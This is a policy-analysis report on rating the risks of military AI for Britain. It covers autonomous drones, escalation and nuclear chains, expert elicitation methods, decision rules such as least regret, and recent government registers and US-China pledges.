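The table below applies both adjustments to cheap autonomous drones, which find and attack targets without a pilot. In this hypothetical, all four actors and their opponents can buy such drones for less than $1,000 each by 2031. Each cell rates how this would affect the actor's own goals, compared with a world in which cheap drones still need pilots. An asterisk marks a cell with at least one roughly comparable real case.

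| Actor | Hostile acts short of war | Crisis | Conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | **Loss:** its many overseas bases and ships are easier to attack* | **Mixed:** it can show force without risking crews, but its bases are exposed to a surprise attack* | **Mixed:** it can afford huge numbers, but cheap drones cannot cross the Pacific by themselves |
| United Kingdom | **Loss:** an agent can launch drones from a van near an air base, and Britain may be unable to prove who sent them | **Loss:** a surprise attack could disable much of its small fleet, though not the missile submarine on patrol | **Gain:** a small army gets more firepower, as long as imported parts keep arriving |
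| Small front-line state, such as Estonia | **Loss:** each drone that crosses the border forces a choice between shooting and doing nothing* | **Mixed:** it can prepare its defences within hours, but Russia can also attack with less warning | **Gain:** it can cover more of its border until allies arrive, although its towns are within range* |
| Armed group | **Gain:** a few people can damage an expensive target* | **Mixed:** an attack could start a war the group wants, or unite both states against it | **Mixed:** its drones resist jamming, but an army can buy far more of them |

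Averaging the British row would hide the main result, that the same drones make Britain more vulnerable before a war and stronger during one. The table also helps predict disagreements between allies. Estonia has a strong reason to buy such drones early and let them attack without waiting for approval. Britain might prefer tighter rules, because it has more to lose if a drone makes a mistake during a crisis.

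### Three faults to look for

Broad classes can turn into stereotypes. Black and colleagues' examples of small states include Singapore and Switzerland, which are too wealthy to be a good guide to poorer countries of a similar size. Russia, the most important rival in the British example, does not appear among their examples of superpowers, middle powers or small states. It has far fewer resources than the United States or China but one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. The analysts can use the classes to check that they have not left anyone out, but they should rate named actors by their individual features.

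Analysts can also easily present the client's view as everyone's. The study's table on superpowers lists the danger that rivalry with China will draw American attention away from Europe. That is a danger for Britain, but many officials in Washington might consider the shift a sensible use of American forces. Similarly, the table on small states includes chances for other countries to gain influence over them. This is reasonable in a study for the British government, as long as readers know whose gains and losses it counts. Before using such a table to predict another government's behaviour, the analysts should ask a specialist on that country to redo it.

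Finally, a grid encourages people to fill every cell, whether or not they have evidence. Only five of the twelve cells in the drone table have an asterisk, and the cases behind them mostly involve drones with pilots or preset routes. The evidence for the front-line state in wartime comes from Ukraine, which has a far larger population and army than Estonia. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) raises a similar problem with biological tests, whose measurements can be far from an estimate of real-world risk. Analysts should label any cell based only on reasoning, and leave it blank if even the reasoning is weak.

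### The ratings for the British example

The analysts can now fill in the row for the empowerment of non-state actors.

| Scenario | National impact | International impact | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drones, loss:** An armed group uses self-guiding drones to destroy a British military aircraft or disable a warship, and would have failed without AI | Significant | Significant | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Low |
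| **Biological attack, loss:** A group that would have failed without AI makes a biological weapon and kills more than 10,000 people in Britain | Catastrophic | Severe | Remote chance (about 0.1%, but possibly above 1%) | Low |
| **Counter-terrorism, gain:** AI reveals a plot to attack people in Britain that the police would otherwise have missed | Significant | Below the scale | Likely (55–75%) | Low |

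Armed groups already have drones and reasons to attack British forces, but AI would have to make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. The gain is likely because British police and intelligence services search large amounts of data and would need only one success in five years. Confidence is low because these services rarely reveal how they found a plot.

The biological estimate multiplies three probabilities. The analysts give a 10% chance that a group seriously tries to make such a weapon for use against Britain, a 10% chance that AI then turns failure into success, and a 10% chance that the attack kills more than 10,000 people. The result is 0.1%. Less favourable estimates of 20%, 30% and 20% give 1.2%, so the rating covers several bands. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would improve the second estimate, but it could not show how many groups intend to try.

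## Combining the ratings and testing them

The five main rows of the British matrix now contain 20 scenarios. For each row, the table shows the highest-impact gain and the highest-impact loss. The impact column gives national impact first and international impact second, except under repression, where harm to people comes second.

| Row | Direction and scenario | Impact | Likelihood | Confidence | Evidence that would change the rating |
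|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and lethality | **Gain:** NATO can hit twice as many Russian targets in the first week of a war | Severe, severe | 55–75% | Moderate | A large exercise in which NATO runs out of munitions before targets |
| | **Loss:** NATO no longer expects to hold the Baltic states against Russian self-guiding drones | Severe, severe | 25–35% | Low | Hit rates of AI-guided and hand-flown drones under the same jamming |
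| Attack and defence | **Gain:** a Baltic town costs Russia at least 50% more to take | Severe, severe | 40% to just under 50% | Low | Trials of autonomous drones against NATO's ground defences |
| | **Loss:** Russia can damage British ports and air bases at half the cost | Severe, significant | 25–35% | Low | Interception rates and the full cost of each interception |
| Escalation | **Gain:** AI exposes an apparent attack as an accident or forgery, and NATO holds back | Significant, significant | 10–20% | Low | Exercises that compare teams with and without AI |
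| | **Loss:** AI turns a crisis into a major war between NATO and Russia | Severe, severe | 1–5% | Low | Records of how leaders used AI advice in a real crisis |
| Nuclear deterrence | **Gain:** AI exposes a false missile warning before it reaches leaders | Significant, significant | 25–35% | Low | Declassified records of false alarms |
| | **Loss:** Russia or a NATO country uses a nuclear weapon against the other side because of AI | Catastrophic, catastrophic | 0.2–1% | Low | Changes in Russian alert levels or launch authority |
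| Repression | **Gain:** investigators use AI to expose secret detention, and at least 1,000 people go free | Significant, limited | 10–20% | Low | Documented releases after such investigations |
| | **Loss:** a government imprisons more than 1 million people whom it could not have found or controlled without AI | Significant, extreme | 1–5% | Low | Police files that show how officers found the people they detained |

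### Why the rows cannot be added up

A minister may want a single figure for the whole matrix, but turning the words into points and adding them would bring back the faults of ordinal scales. Adding exact probabilities would not work either, because the rows overlap. If attacking becomes easier for Russia, its leaders may be more willing to turn a crisis into a war. Most of the estimated chance of nuclear use comes from wars that the escalation row already includes.

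Adding the ratings would also hide how small increases multiply. The figures in the next table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for Britain.

| Step | Without AI | AI raises each step by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis occurs | 10% | 12% |
| The crisis becomes a war | 20% | 24% |
| The war turns nuclear | 5% | 6% |
| **All three steps** | **0.1%** | **0.17%** |

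The chance of nuclear war rises by 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. Yet no single row looks alarming. The chance of a crisis goes from 10% to 12%, the chance of a war from 2% to 2.9%, and the chance of nuclear war from 0.1% to 0.17%. All three stay in the same band on the British scale.

Reductions in risk multiply too. Suppose AI still raises the probability of each of the first two steps by a fifth, but better early warning cuts the probability of the last by a third. The combined probability is then 0.096%, slightly lower than without AI. Drones and sensors that made a Baltic town harder to capture could also reduce the chance that a crisis becomes a war.

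The steps may also share a cause, such as flawed software that Russian leaders trust throughout a conflict. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI raises the probability of every step by 40%, and otherwise it raises none of them. The average increase per step is still 20%, but the chance of nuclear war now rises by 87% on average instead of 73%, because the increases happen together.

Repression is mostly outside this chain. The exception is the coup scenario, which would affect the rows on war.

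### Finding the judgement that matters most

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. In a chain like this one, doubling any step doubles the total, so the most important judgement is the one whose plausible range is widest relative to its value. The ranges below are also invented.

| Step that changes | Central figure | Plausible range | Chance of nuclear war |
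|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis occurs | 10% | 5–15% | 0.05–0.15% |
| The crisis becomes a war | 20% | 10–30% | 0.05–0.15% |
| The war turns nuclear | 5% | 1–20% | 0.02–0.4% |

The last step matters most because it has the widest range. More research on how often crises occur would therefore narrow the result only a little.

AI's own effect needs a separate test. If AI raised the probability of each step by 10% instead of 20%, the chance of nuclear war would rise by 33%. If it raised each probability by 30%, the chance of war would rise by 120%. These results do not depend on the starting figures, so two analysts who disagree widely about the danger of nuclear war can still agree on the percentage by which AI increases it.

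Changing every input at once gives a total between 0.005% and 0.9%, but all three figures are unlikely to lie at the same extreme. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, address this with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each expert's range, combines the values, and repeats this many times. The output shows which totals are common and which are rare. They also recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that use probabilities to record how one event depends on another. Without some record of these dependencies, a simulation would miss the shared causes described above.

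Murray and his co-authors, who work at SaferAI, have tested their method mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption, so it suits the rows on escalation and nuclear deterrence better than the row on economic disruption. They also point out that there is little data on harm caused by AI to check such models against.

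### Collecting estimates from several experts

Most of the figures in the British matrix are judgements, so they depend on whom the analysts ask and how. A common method is the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. For the British example it could work like this:

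1. Each expert reads the same scenario and evidence, and privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the truth lies between them.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts discuss the differences, starting with the people who gave the highest and lowest figures.
4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
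5. The facilitator combines the second estimates and reports how far apart they are.

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* explains that hiding raters' names limits the influence of seniority and reputation. This matters in a defence ministry, where a colonel may hesitate to contradict a general.

The discussion helps partly because it lets people correct misread questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, participants predicted conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, and researchers later compared the answers with what happened. Participants estimated, among other things, how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on each survey tow. One participant confused this figure with coral cover and answered 60, then corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Someone who misread "nuclear use by 2031" as "nuclear use in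 any one year" could distort an average just as badly.

However, the method is slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert for a single type of ransomware attack. The analysts in London could use the full procedure only for the few judgements that the sensitivity test shows to be important.

How the facilitator combines the answers can affect the rating as much as the answers do. Suppose nine experts put the chance of an event at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is about 1.1%, which is two levels higher on the British scale. The analysts should report both figures and the outlier's reasons, because that person may know something the others do not.

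### How good are such estimates?

Early results for the IDEA protocol are encouraging. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, it performed well compared with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it has helped groups predict accurately which scientific findings other researchers could reproduce. But those questions can be answered fairly soon, unlike most questions in the British matrix.

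In a study of African wildlife, *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, the uncertainty around the experts' average scores fell after discussion for 85% of the vertebrate scores and 88% of the plant scores. This shows that the experts agreed more closely, which they could have done even if their scores were wrong.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied the kind of people the analysts would consult, collecting 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When the officials said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. More than two thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

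Officials also tended to believe whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some of them, for example, how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. The analysts could run the same check by asking half their experts for the chance that AI will make a Baltic town harder to take, and the other half for the chance that it will not.

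The bias can be partly corrected. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence made significantly better estimates. But the survey measured quick intuitions, mostly about present facts, and Friedman notes that group discussion can reduce such errors or make them worse.

He suggests treating a judgement of 10% as closer to 40%. This makes sense for the statements in his survey but not for nuclear use by 2031, because rare disasters happen far less often than survey statements turn out to be true.

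The analysts have good reason to include both subject experts and skilled forecasters on the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared subject experts with "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, although short-term accuracy may not carry over to rare catastrophes.

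Simulating an expert panel with a language model is cheaper than convening one. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a panel in which a model plays all the experts and the mediator. Analysts can rerun it with one piece of evidence changed, which would be impractical with busy officials. But the simulated experts probably share the model's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different careers.

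### A survey of 272 experts

The analysts can compare their estimates with those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

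| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The survey's figure of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks measures something very different from the British estimate of less than 1% for nuclear use, so the two need not conflict. The survey covers the whole world and includes criminals as well as armed forces. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the survey even if it killed nobody.

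The survey figures may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues point out that subject experts often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those estimates were for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

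The survey illustrates the danger of combining rows. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if the same event caused all 18 catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined risk, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

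The published range for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows only the uncertainty about the experts' average. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The analysts should publish the anonymous individual estimates for their own matrix so that readers can see whether a figure of 2% reflects broad agreement or a compromise between 0.1% and 10%.

### Trying the matrix in an exercise

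A table-top exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis, can reveal when a well-researched matrix is of little help to the people who have to use it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, RAND, 2026) describes three such exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

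In the first stage of the crisis, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download. The government could pressure the company behind FlowGPT, but it had no such influence over the second model.

The officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on its developer's account. Both problems could affect the British matrix. A rating of "severe" is little use in a crisis if ministers do not know what to do differently when an event reaches that level, and a confidence rating is misleading if all the evidence comes from the company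 that sells the software.

The analysts could borrow the format of these exercises, although the exercises dealt with criminal misuse of civilian AI and did not test an impact matrix. They could give the matrix to one group of officials and only a written briefing to another, then take both groups through a crisis in which a British drone fires on a Russian patrol boat. Observers would record whether the officials consulted the matrix, whether they agreed on what its terms meant, and whether they noticed when new information should have changed a rating. If both groups performed equally well, the analysts would need to simplify the matrix or explain it better.

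The results of one session can depend heavily on who takes part. For *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND ran one scenario about a robot insurgency four times. Repeating the British exercise in the same way would help distinguish faults in the matrix from the habits of one group.

### Checks for a reviewer

*The AQuA Book* (2025), British government guidance from the Government Analysis Function, requires someone independent of the analysts to check every analysis as thoroughly as its importance and complexity warrant. For the British matrix, the reviewer should ask four questions.

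**The reviewer can test whether the ratings are reproducible** by giving a second team the scenarios and evidence, but not the ratings, and comparing the results. Teams can often agree by chance when most ratings are the same. Nine of the ten confidence ratings in the table above are "low", and if each team gave that rating to a random 90% of cells, they would agree on at least 81% of cells on average. Likelihoods are a better test because they vary more. The reviewer should also compare the teams' reasons, since both might choose 25–35%, one because of drone trials and the other because the middle of the scale felt safe.

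**Does each cell have a source?** Under the guidance, a log should record each assumption's effect and reliability, when and why it was made, and who approved it. For cells that rest on reasoning alone, the log should also show how much the rating would change if the assumption were wrong.

**Is there a date for review?** The guidance suggests setting a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis without a fresh check. Ratings with a fixed end date go out of date even if nothing happens, because less time remains. The analysts gave a 13% chance of a limited clash by the end of 2031. If the risk is spread evenly over the five years and no clash has occurred by the end of 2029, the chance for the remaining two years is only about 5%. A yearly review would be enough to correct this, but AI is advancing fast enough that the analysts should check the evidence every six months.

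The analysts should list in advance the events that would trigger an earlier update and name a person to watch for each one. When they change a rating, they should also check the rows that depend on it.

| Event | Rows to check first |
|---|---|
| Self-guiding drones get through a NATO air-defence system in large numbers | Mass and lethality; attack and defence |
| NATO and Russian forces exchange fire after a machine's error | Escalation; nuclear deterrence |
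| A navy shows that it can track submarines in the open ocean | Nuclear deterrence |
| Russia gives local commanders more authority to launch nuclear weapons | Nuclear deterrence; escalation |
| A supplier withdraws AI software on which British forces depend | Mass and lethality; attack and defence |
| Leaked police files show how a government used AI to select people for detention | Repression |

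## Using the ratings to choose policy

A high rating shows ministers where a danger lies, but not whether they can do anything about it. Before the analysts in London recommend a policy, they also have to ask what Britain could change, who would have to act, and what it would cost.

Nuclear use has the worst impact in the British matrix, but British ministers have little influence over whether a major war turns nuclear. A cyber attack by a hostile state that disrupts an essential service for more than a week is less serious, but ministries and water companies can reduce the risk by updating their own computers, without Russia's agreement.

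Suppose the Treasury can fund one of two programmes, each costing £100 million. The first lowers the chance that AI leads to nuclear use from 0.30% to 0.29%. The second lowers the chance of the cyber disruption from 65% to 45%. The second reduction is 2,000 times as large, so the first programme is better value only if nuclear use would be more than 2,000 times as bad as the disruption. A war that killed a million people would probably be that bad, but a single weapon exploded over an empty sea as a warning might not be. The choice depends on what each programme achieves for its money, which the matrix does not show.

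### RAND Europe's toolkit

Black and colleagues propose eight measures in three groups. One measure speeds up Britain's adoption of military AI and prepares the country for its misuse. Another restricts adversaries, for example through export controls on chips. The other six shape international rules, from sharing knowledge about the risks to small-group agreements on nuclear and biological dangers.

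The study then describes how each measure could help with each of its ten priority issues. This table summarizes the entries for six of those issues.

| Issue | Speed up adoption | Restrict adversaries | Shape international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and lethality | Outperform adversaries in military AI | – | Learn what helps or hinders reform |
| Attack and defence | Develop AI and ways to defeat an opponent's AI | Undermine attempts to gain a military advantage | Build trust so that nobody feels forced to strike first |
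| Escalation | Have a range of options for deterring an attack | – | Build trust and reduce the danger at likely flashpoints |
| Nuclear deterrence | Have a range of options for deterring an attack | – | Agree limits on AI in nuclear command; use AI to verify arms control |
| Repression | – | Counter the spread of repressive tools | Warn buyers about depending on Chinese and Russian AI |
| Non-state actors | – | Limit the spread of AI to armed groups | Work with all states against terrorist misuse |

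The study lists no way of restricting adversaries under escalation or nuclear deterrence, which makes sense because a rival whose systems are under attack may become more dangerous in a crisis. Under repression, the study mainly discusses sales to other governments. Stopping those sales would do little for exiles in Britain, who are the most likely victims according to the British matrix.

The mapping shows what a measure is for, but the analysts would have to add how much it would reduce a risk, what it would cost and how long it would take. Black and colleagues warn that international agreements can take years or decades. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate cannot improve a rating for 2031, although an emergency phone line might.

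### When one measure undermines another

The study suggests speeding up adoption by buying systems that meet 60–80% of the requirement and improving them with users' feedback. It also calls for international norms for testing and certifying military AI. Buying unfinished software may be sensible for scheduling aircraft repairs, but an unfinished armed drone near the Russian border could cause the kind of accident that testing should prevent.

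The study also recommends developing ways to corrupt an opponent's training data. Yet it suggests building confidence by not jamming other countries' uncrewed vehicles, so that they can still contact a human operator. Jamming a Russian drone may save lives in a war, but in a crisis it might leave the decision to fire to the drone's software. Unlike jamming, which Britain can switch off, corrupted training data causes errors that stay in the software. A Russian system that Britain had sabotaged in peacetime could, years later, misclassify a British patrol as an attack.

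The hardest conflict is between adopting AI faster and reassuring a rival. Black and colleagues argue that Britain will have more influence if it negotiates from strength, but that talks also require trust and compromise. They describe the balance as delicate. In the British matrix, software that lets NATO hit twice as many targets also makes Russia more likely to keep more nuclear weapons ready to fire.

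In a later chapter, Black argues for using hard and soft power together to avoid unintended escalation. Britain could, for example, deploy the software and promise not to use it against Russia's nuclear forces. Russia could not inspect the code, so Britain would need to back the promise with something visible, such as keeping certain missiles out of range. The analysts could then watch Russian exercises for signs of fear and see whether Moscow offers to talk.

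Restrictions can backfire too. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus in China that more American controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Chinese commentators have an interest in discouraging controls, so this is weak evidence, but the argument is plausible. Controls may slow a rival for several years but leave the country imposing them with less influence afterwards. For an assessment that ends in 2031, the delay may matter more than the lost influence.

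### Choosing without reliable likelihoods

Most likelihoods in the British matrix are given with low confidence, so ministers may not want to base a policy on them. They could instead choose the policy with the least regret, meaning the smallest gap between its result and the best result any available policy could have achieved in the same future.

Suppose Britain can adopt self-guiding drones as fast as possible, hold back and negotiate limits, or adopt them but require human approval for every strike. The table gives each policy an invented score out of 100 in each of three futures, with the regret in brackets.

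| Policy | Russia automates quickly | Accidents are the main danger | AI adds little | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fast | 70 (0) | 30 (50) | 50 (20) | 50 |
| Hold back | 10 (60) | 80 (0) | 70 (0) | 60 |
| Adopt with limits | 45 (25) | 65 (15) | 60 (10) | 25 |

Adopting with limits is not the best policy in any of these futures, but its largest regret is half that of the next policy.

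This method ignores likelihoods, which is a drawback if the analysts know something about them. Suppose they consider the second and third futures equally likely. Adopting fast then has the highest average score if the chance that Russia automates quickly is above about 47%. Holding back is best if that chance is below about 26%, and adopting with limits is best in between. Experts who can't agree on an exact figure may still agree on which of these ranges it falls in.

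Another weakness of least regret is that an option nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose an official adds a fourth policy, under which no weapon needs human approval. It scores 100 if Russia automates quickly, 0 if accidents are the main danger and 30 if AI adds little. Its largest regret is 80, so it loses. But it raises the best score in the first column from 70 to 100. This raises the largest regret of adopting with limits to 55, while the largest regret of adopting fast stays at 50, so adopting fast now wins. To avoid this, the analysts should remove unacceptable options before calculating regrets.

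Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers helped to develop, looks for the conditions under which a policy fails:

1. The analysts define success, for example that Russia takes no Baltic town and no fighting starts by accident.
2. A computer tests the policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying such things as the drones' error rate and the strength of Russian jamming.
3. The analysts look for what the failures have in common. Adopting with limits might fail mainly when jamming cuts off the person who has to approve a strike.
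4. They change the policy, perhaps by adding a radio link that is harder to jam, and test it again.

The result is only as good as the computer model, and nobody has a reliable model of how Russian leaders would behave. The method is therefore better at finding a policy's weak points than at proving that the policy is safe.

Some measures may be worthwhile in any future. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six types of national strategy and ends with several "no-regret steps". Large programmes rarely qualify, because the money could always have been spent on something else. Keeping target databases up to date comes close to qualifying, because it would help to prevent a strike like the one on the Minab school whether British forces used a lot of AI or none.

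### A test across five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has applied a simpler version of this approach to European policy. In CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators began with more than 40 options and considered how each would perform in five futures:

- AI progress slows.
- A few companies dominate.
- The United States and China race each other.
- A serious incident or warning leads to international cooperation.
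- AI automates its own development.

The evaluators also judged how urgent, politically realistic and difficult each option was, and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept 20 options. It marked an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a significant downside to it in a particular future.

One of the six most urgent options is to use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, which would also help with the cyber scenario in the British matrix. Another is to unify Europe's capital markets so that AI companies can raise money more easily. CFG considers this critical if a few companies dominate or the superpowers race, and less urgent if progress slows. It also rates the political prospects as low, so an option can perform well in every future and still be unlikely to happen.

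The method is quick and easy to follow, but the results depend on the evaluators' opinions, and CFG did not calculate regrets. CFG also judged the options one at a time, although it warns that they depend on one another and that governments should not pick only a few. The analysts in London could avoid this problem by scoring whole packages of options. For example, human approval of drone strikes would be more useful if the drones also had reliable radio links.

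They could use the five AI scenarios for 2030 that the Government Office for Science published in July instead of inventing their own. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the scenarios range from slow progress with little disruption to rapid progress with strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks".

### What Britain has done since 2024

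When the British government published the study by Black and colleagues in October 2024, it said follow-on work would inform its strategy for international engagement. The study urged governments to pay more attention to AI in their national risk registers, and Britain has done so to some extent.

The AI entry in the UK Government's 2025 analysis of chronic risks concentrates on the most advanced general-purpose models. Its main reference to military competition is a warning that an "AI arms race" could make global agreement harder. In the February 2026 parliamentary answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis also mentioned the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's separate AI risk register, which covers defence and loss of control, among other risks. He did not give the register's rating for military AI.

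In July 2026 the British government added seven risks to the National Risk Register. Defence Online (2026) names five of them: cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems; a large digital failure; and interference in British democracy. Some of the new cyber scenarios could theoretically cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. These additions fit the British matrix, which rates cyber disruption as likely, but none of the five is specifically about military AI.

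The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published the same day, warns that threats from other states increase the risk of escalation through miscalculation. It discusses AI in a separate paragraph, on jobs, cyberattacks, deepfakes and public trust. The escalation and nuclear rows of the British matrix cover the link between AI and escalation through miscalculation, which the government's public assessments have hardly explored.

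### Agreements and pledges

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But their countries held no official talks on AI for more than two years after a dialogue in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

The US and China resumed talks in September 2026. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, describes them as the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Donald Trump returned to office. After a summit later that month, the White House and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it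 is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to prevent clashes between their navies. Black and colleagues describe it as a successful model, with rules of acceptable behaviour and ways to report incidents and learn from them. The new channel has no published rules of this kind. The study also recommends direct contact between armed forces, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has led the American side of the talks.

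In November 2026 Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026).

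This promise may not prevent many mistakes even if both governments keep it. People were involved in the American decision to strike the school in Minab, and they still relied on an outdated record. A more useful agreement would specify what the person must check and the minimum time they must have. The promise also does not bind Russia, so it gives the analysts little reason to change their ratings.

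Larger groups of countries have agreed on more detailed principles, but without some of the strongest military powers. Black and colleagues count 57 countries that endorsed a call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The two texts differ, so the numbers are not an exact measure of falling support. Black and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which had less effect because the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

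More than a decade of talks at the United Nations has not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. The expert group that discusses them decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

A pledge should change a rating only if it changes something the analysts can observe. For example, the two governments might successfully use the US-Chinese channel during an incident, or officers in a military exercise might reject a machine's advice because the new rules made them check it.

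### Has a matrix ever changed a decision?

The Covid-19 pandemic is the clearest British example of how risk ratings affect policy. The Cabinet Office says the government uses its classified risk assessment to plan for floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and armed conflict. Before Covid-19, the worst-case scenario for a pandemic was based on influenza. The assessment influenced planning, but this narrow scenario left the country less ready for a different disease. The government has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. The public inquiry into the pandemic recommended a better approach to risk assessment, and the government has published updates on its response.

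The British matrix could cause the same problem. If the escalation row described only a drone firing on a patrol boat, officials might rehearse that event but not a false satellite warning. Two or three contrasting scenarios in each important row would reduce this danger.

Sometimes a policy changes which risks appear in the matrix. Defence Online reports that in July 2026 the British government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from its risk register because the country had become less dependent on Russian gas.

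There is much less evidence for military AI. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* reports that officials across government have used its earlier scenarios to stress test policies, but such tests do not necessarily change policy. There seems to be no public evidence that RAND Europe's ratings changed a British decision. The government had already listed AI as a chronic risk in 2023, before the study began, so its later work on AI risks may have had other causes. The study may still have influenced decisions that remain secret.

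The analysts could collect better evidence themselves by asking ministers to rank five possible programmes before and after seeing the matrix, and to explain any changes. If the ranking stayed the same, the matrix probably made no difference to that choice.

Defence Online reports that in 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in Operation Albiston Shadow, the largest British home defence exercise in decades. The government is also revising its "War Books", the classified crisis plans it last updated in 2004. The analysts could propose an AI-related incident for the exercise and record whether the matrix, or what officials learned from using it, led to a change in those plans.
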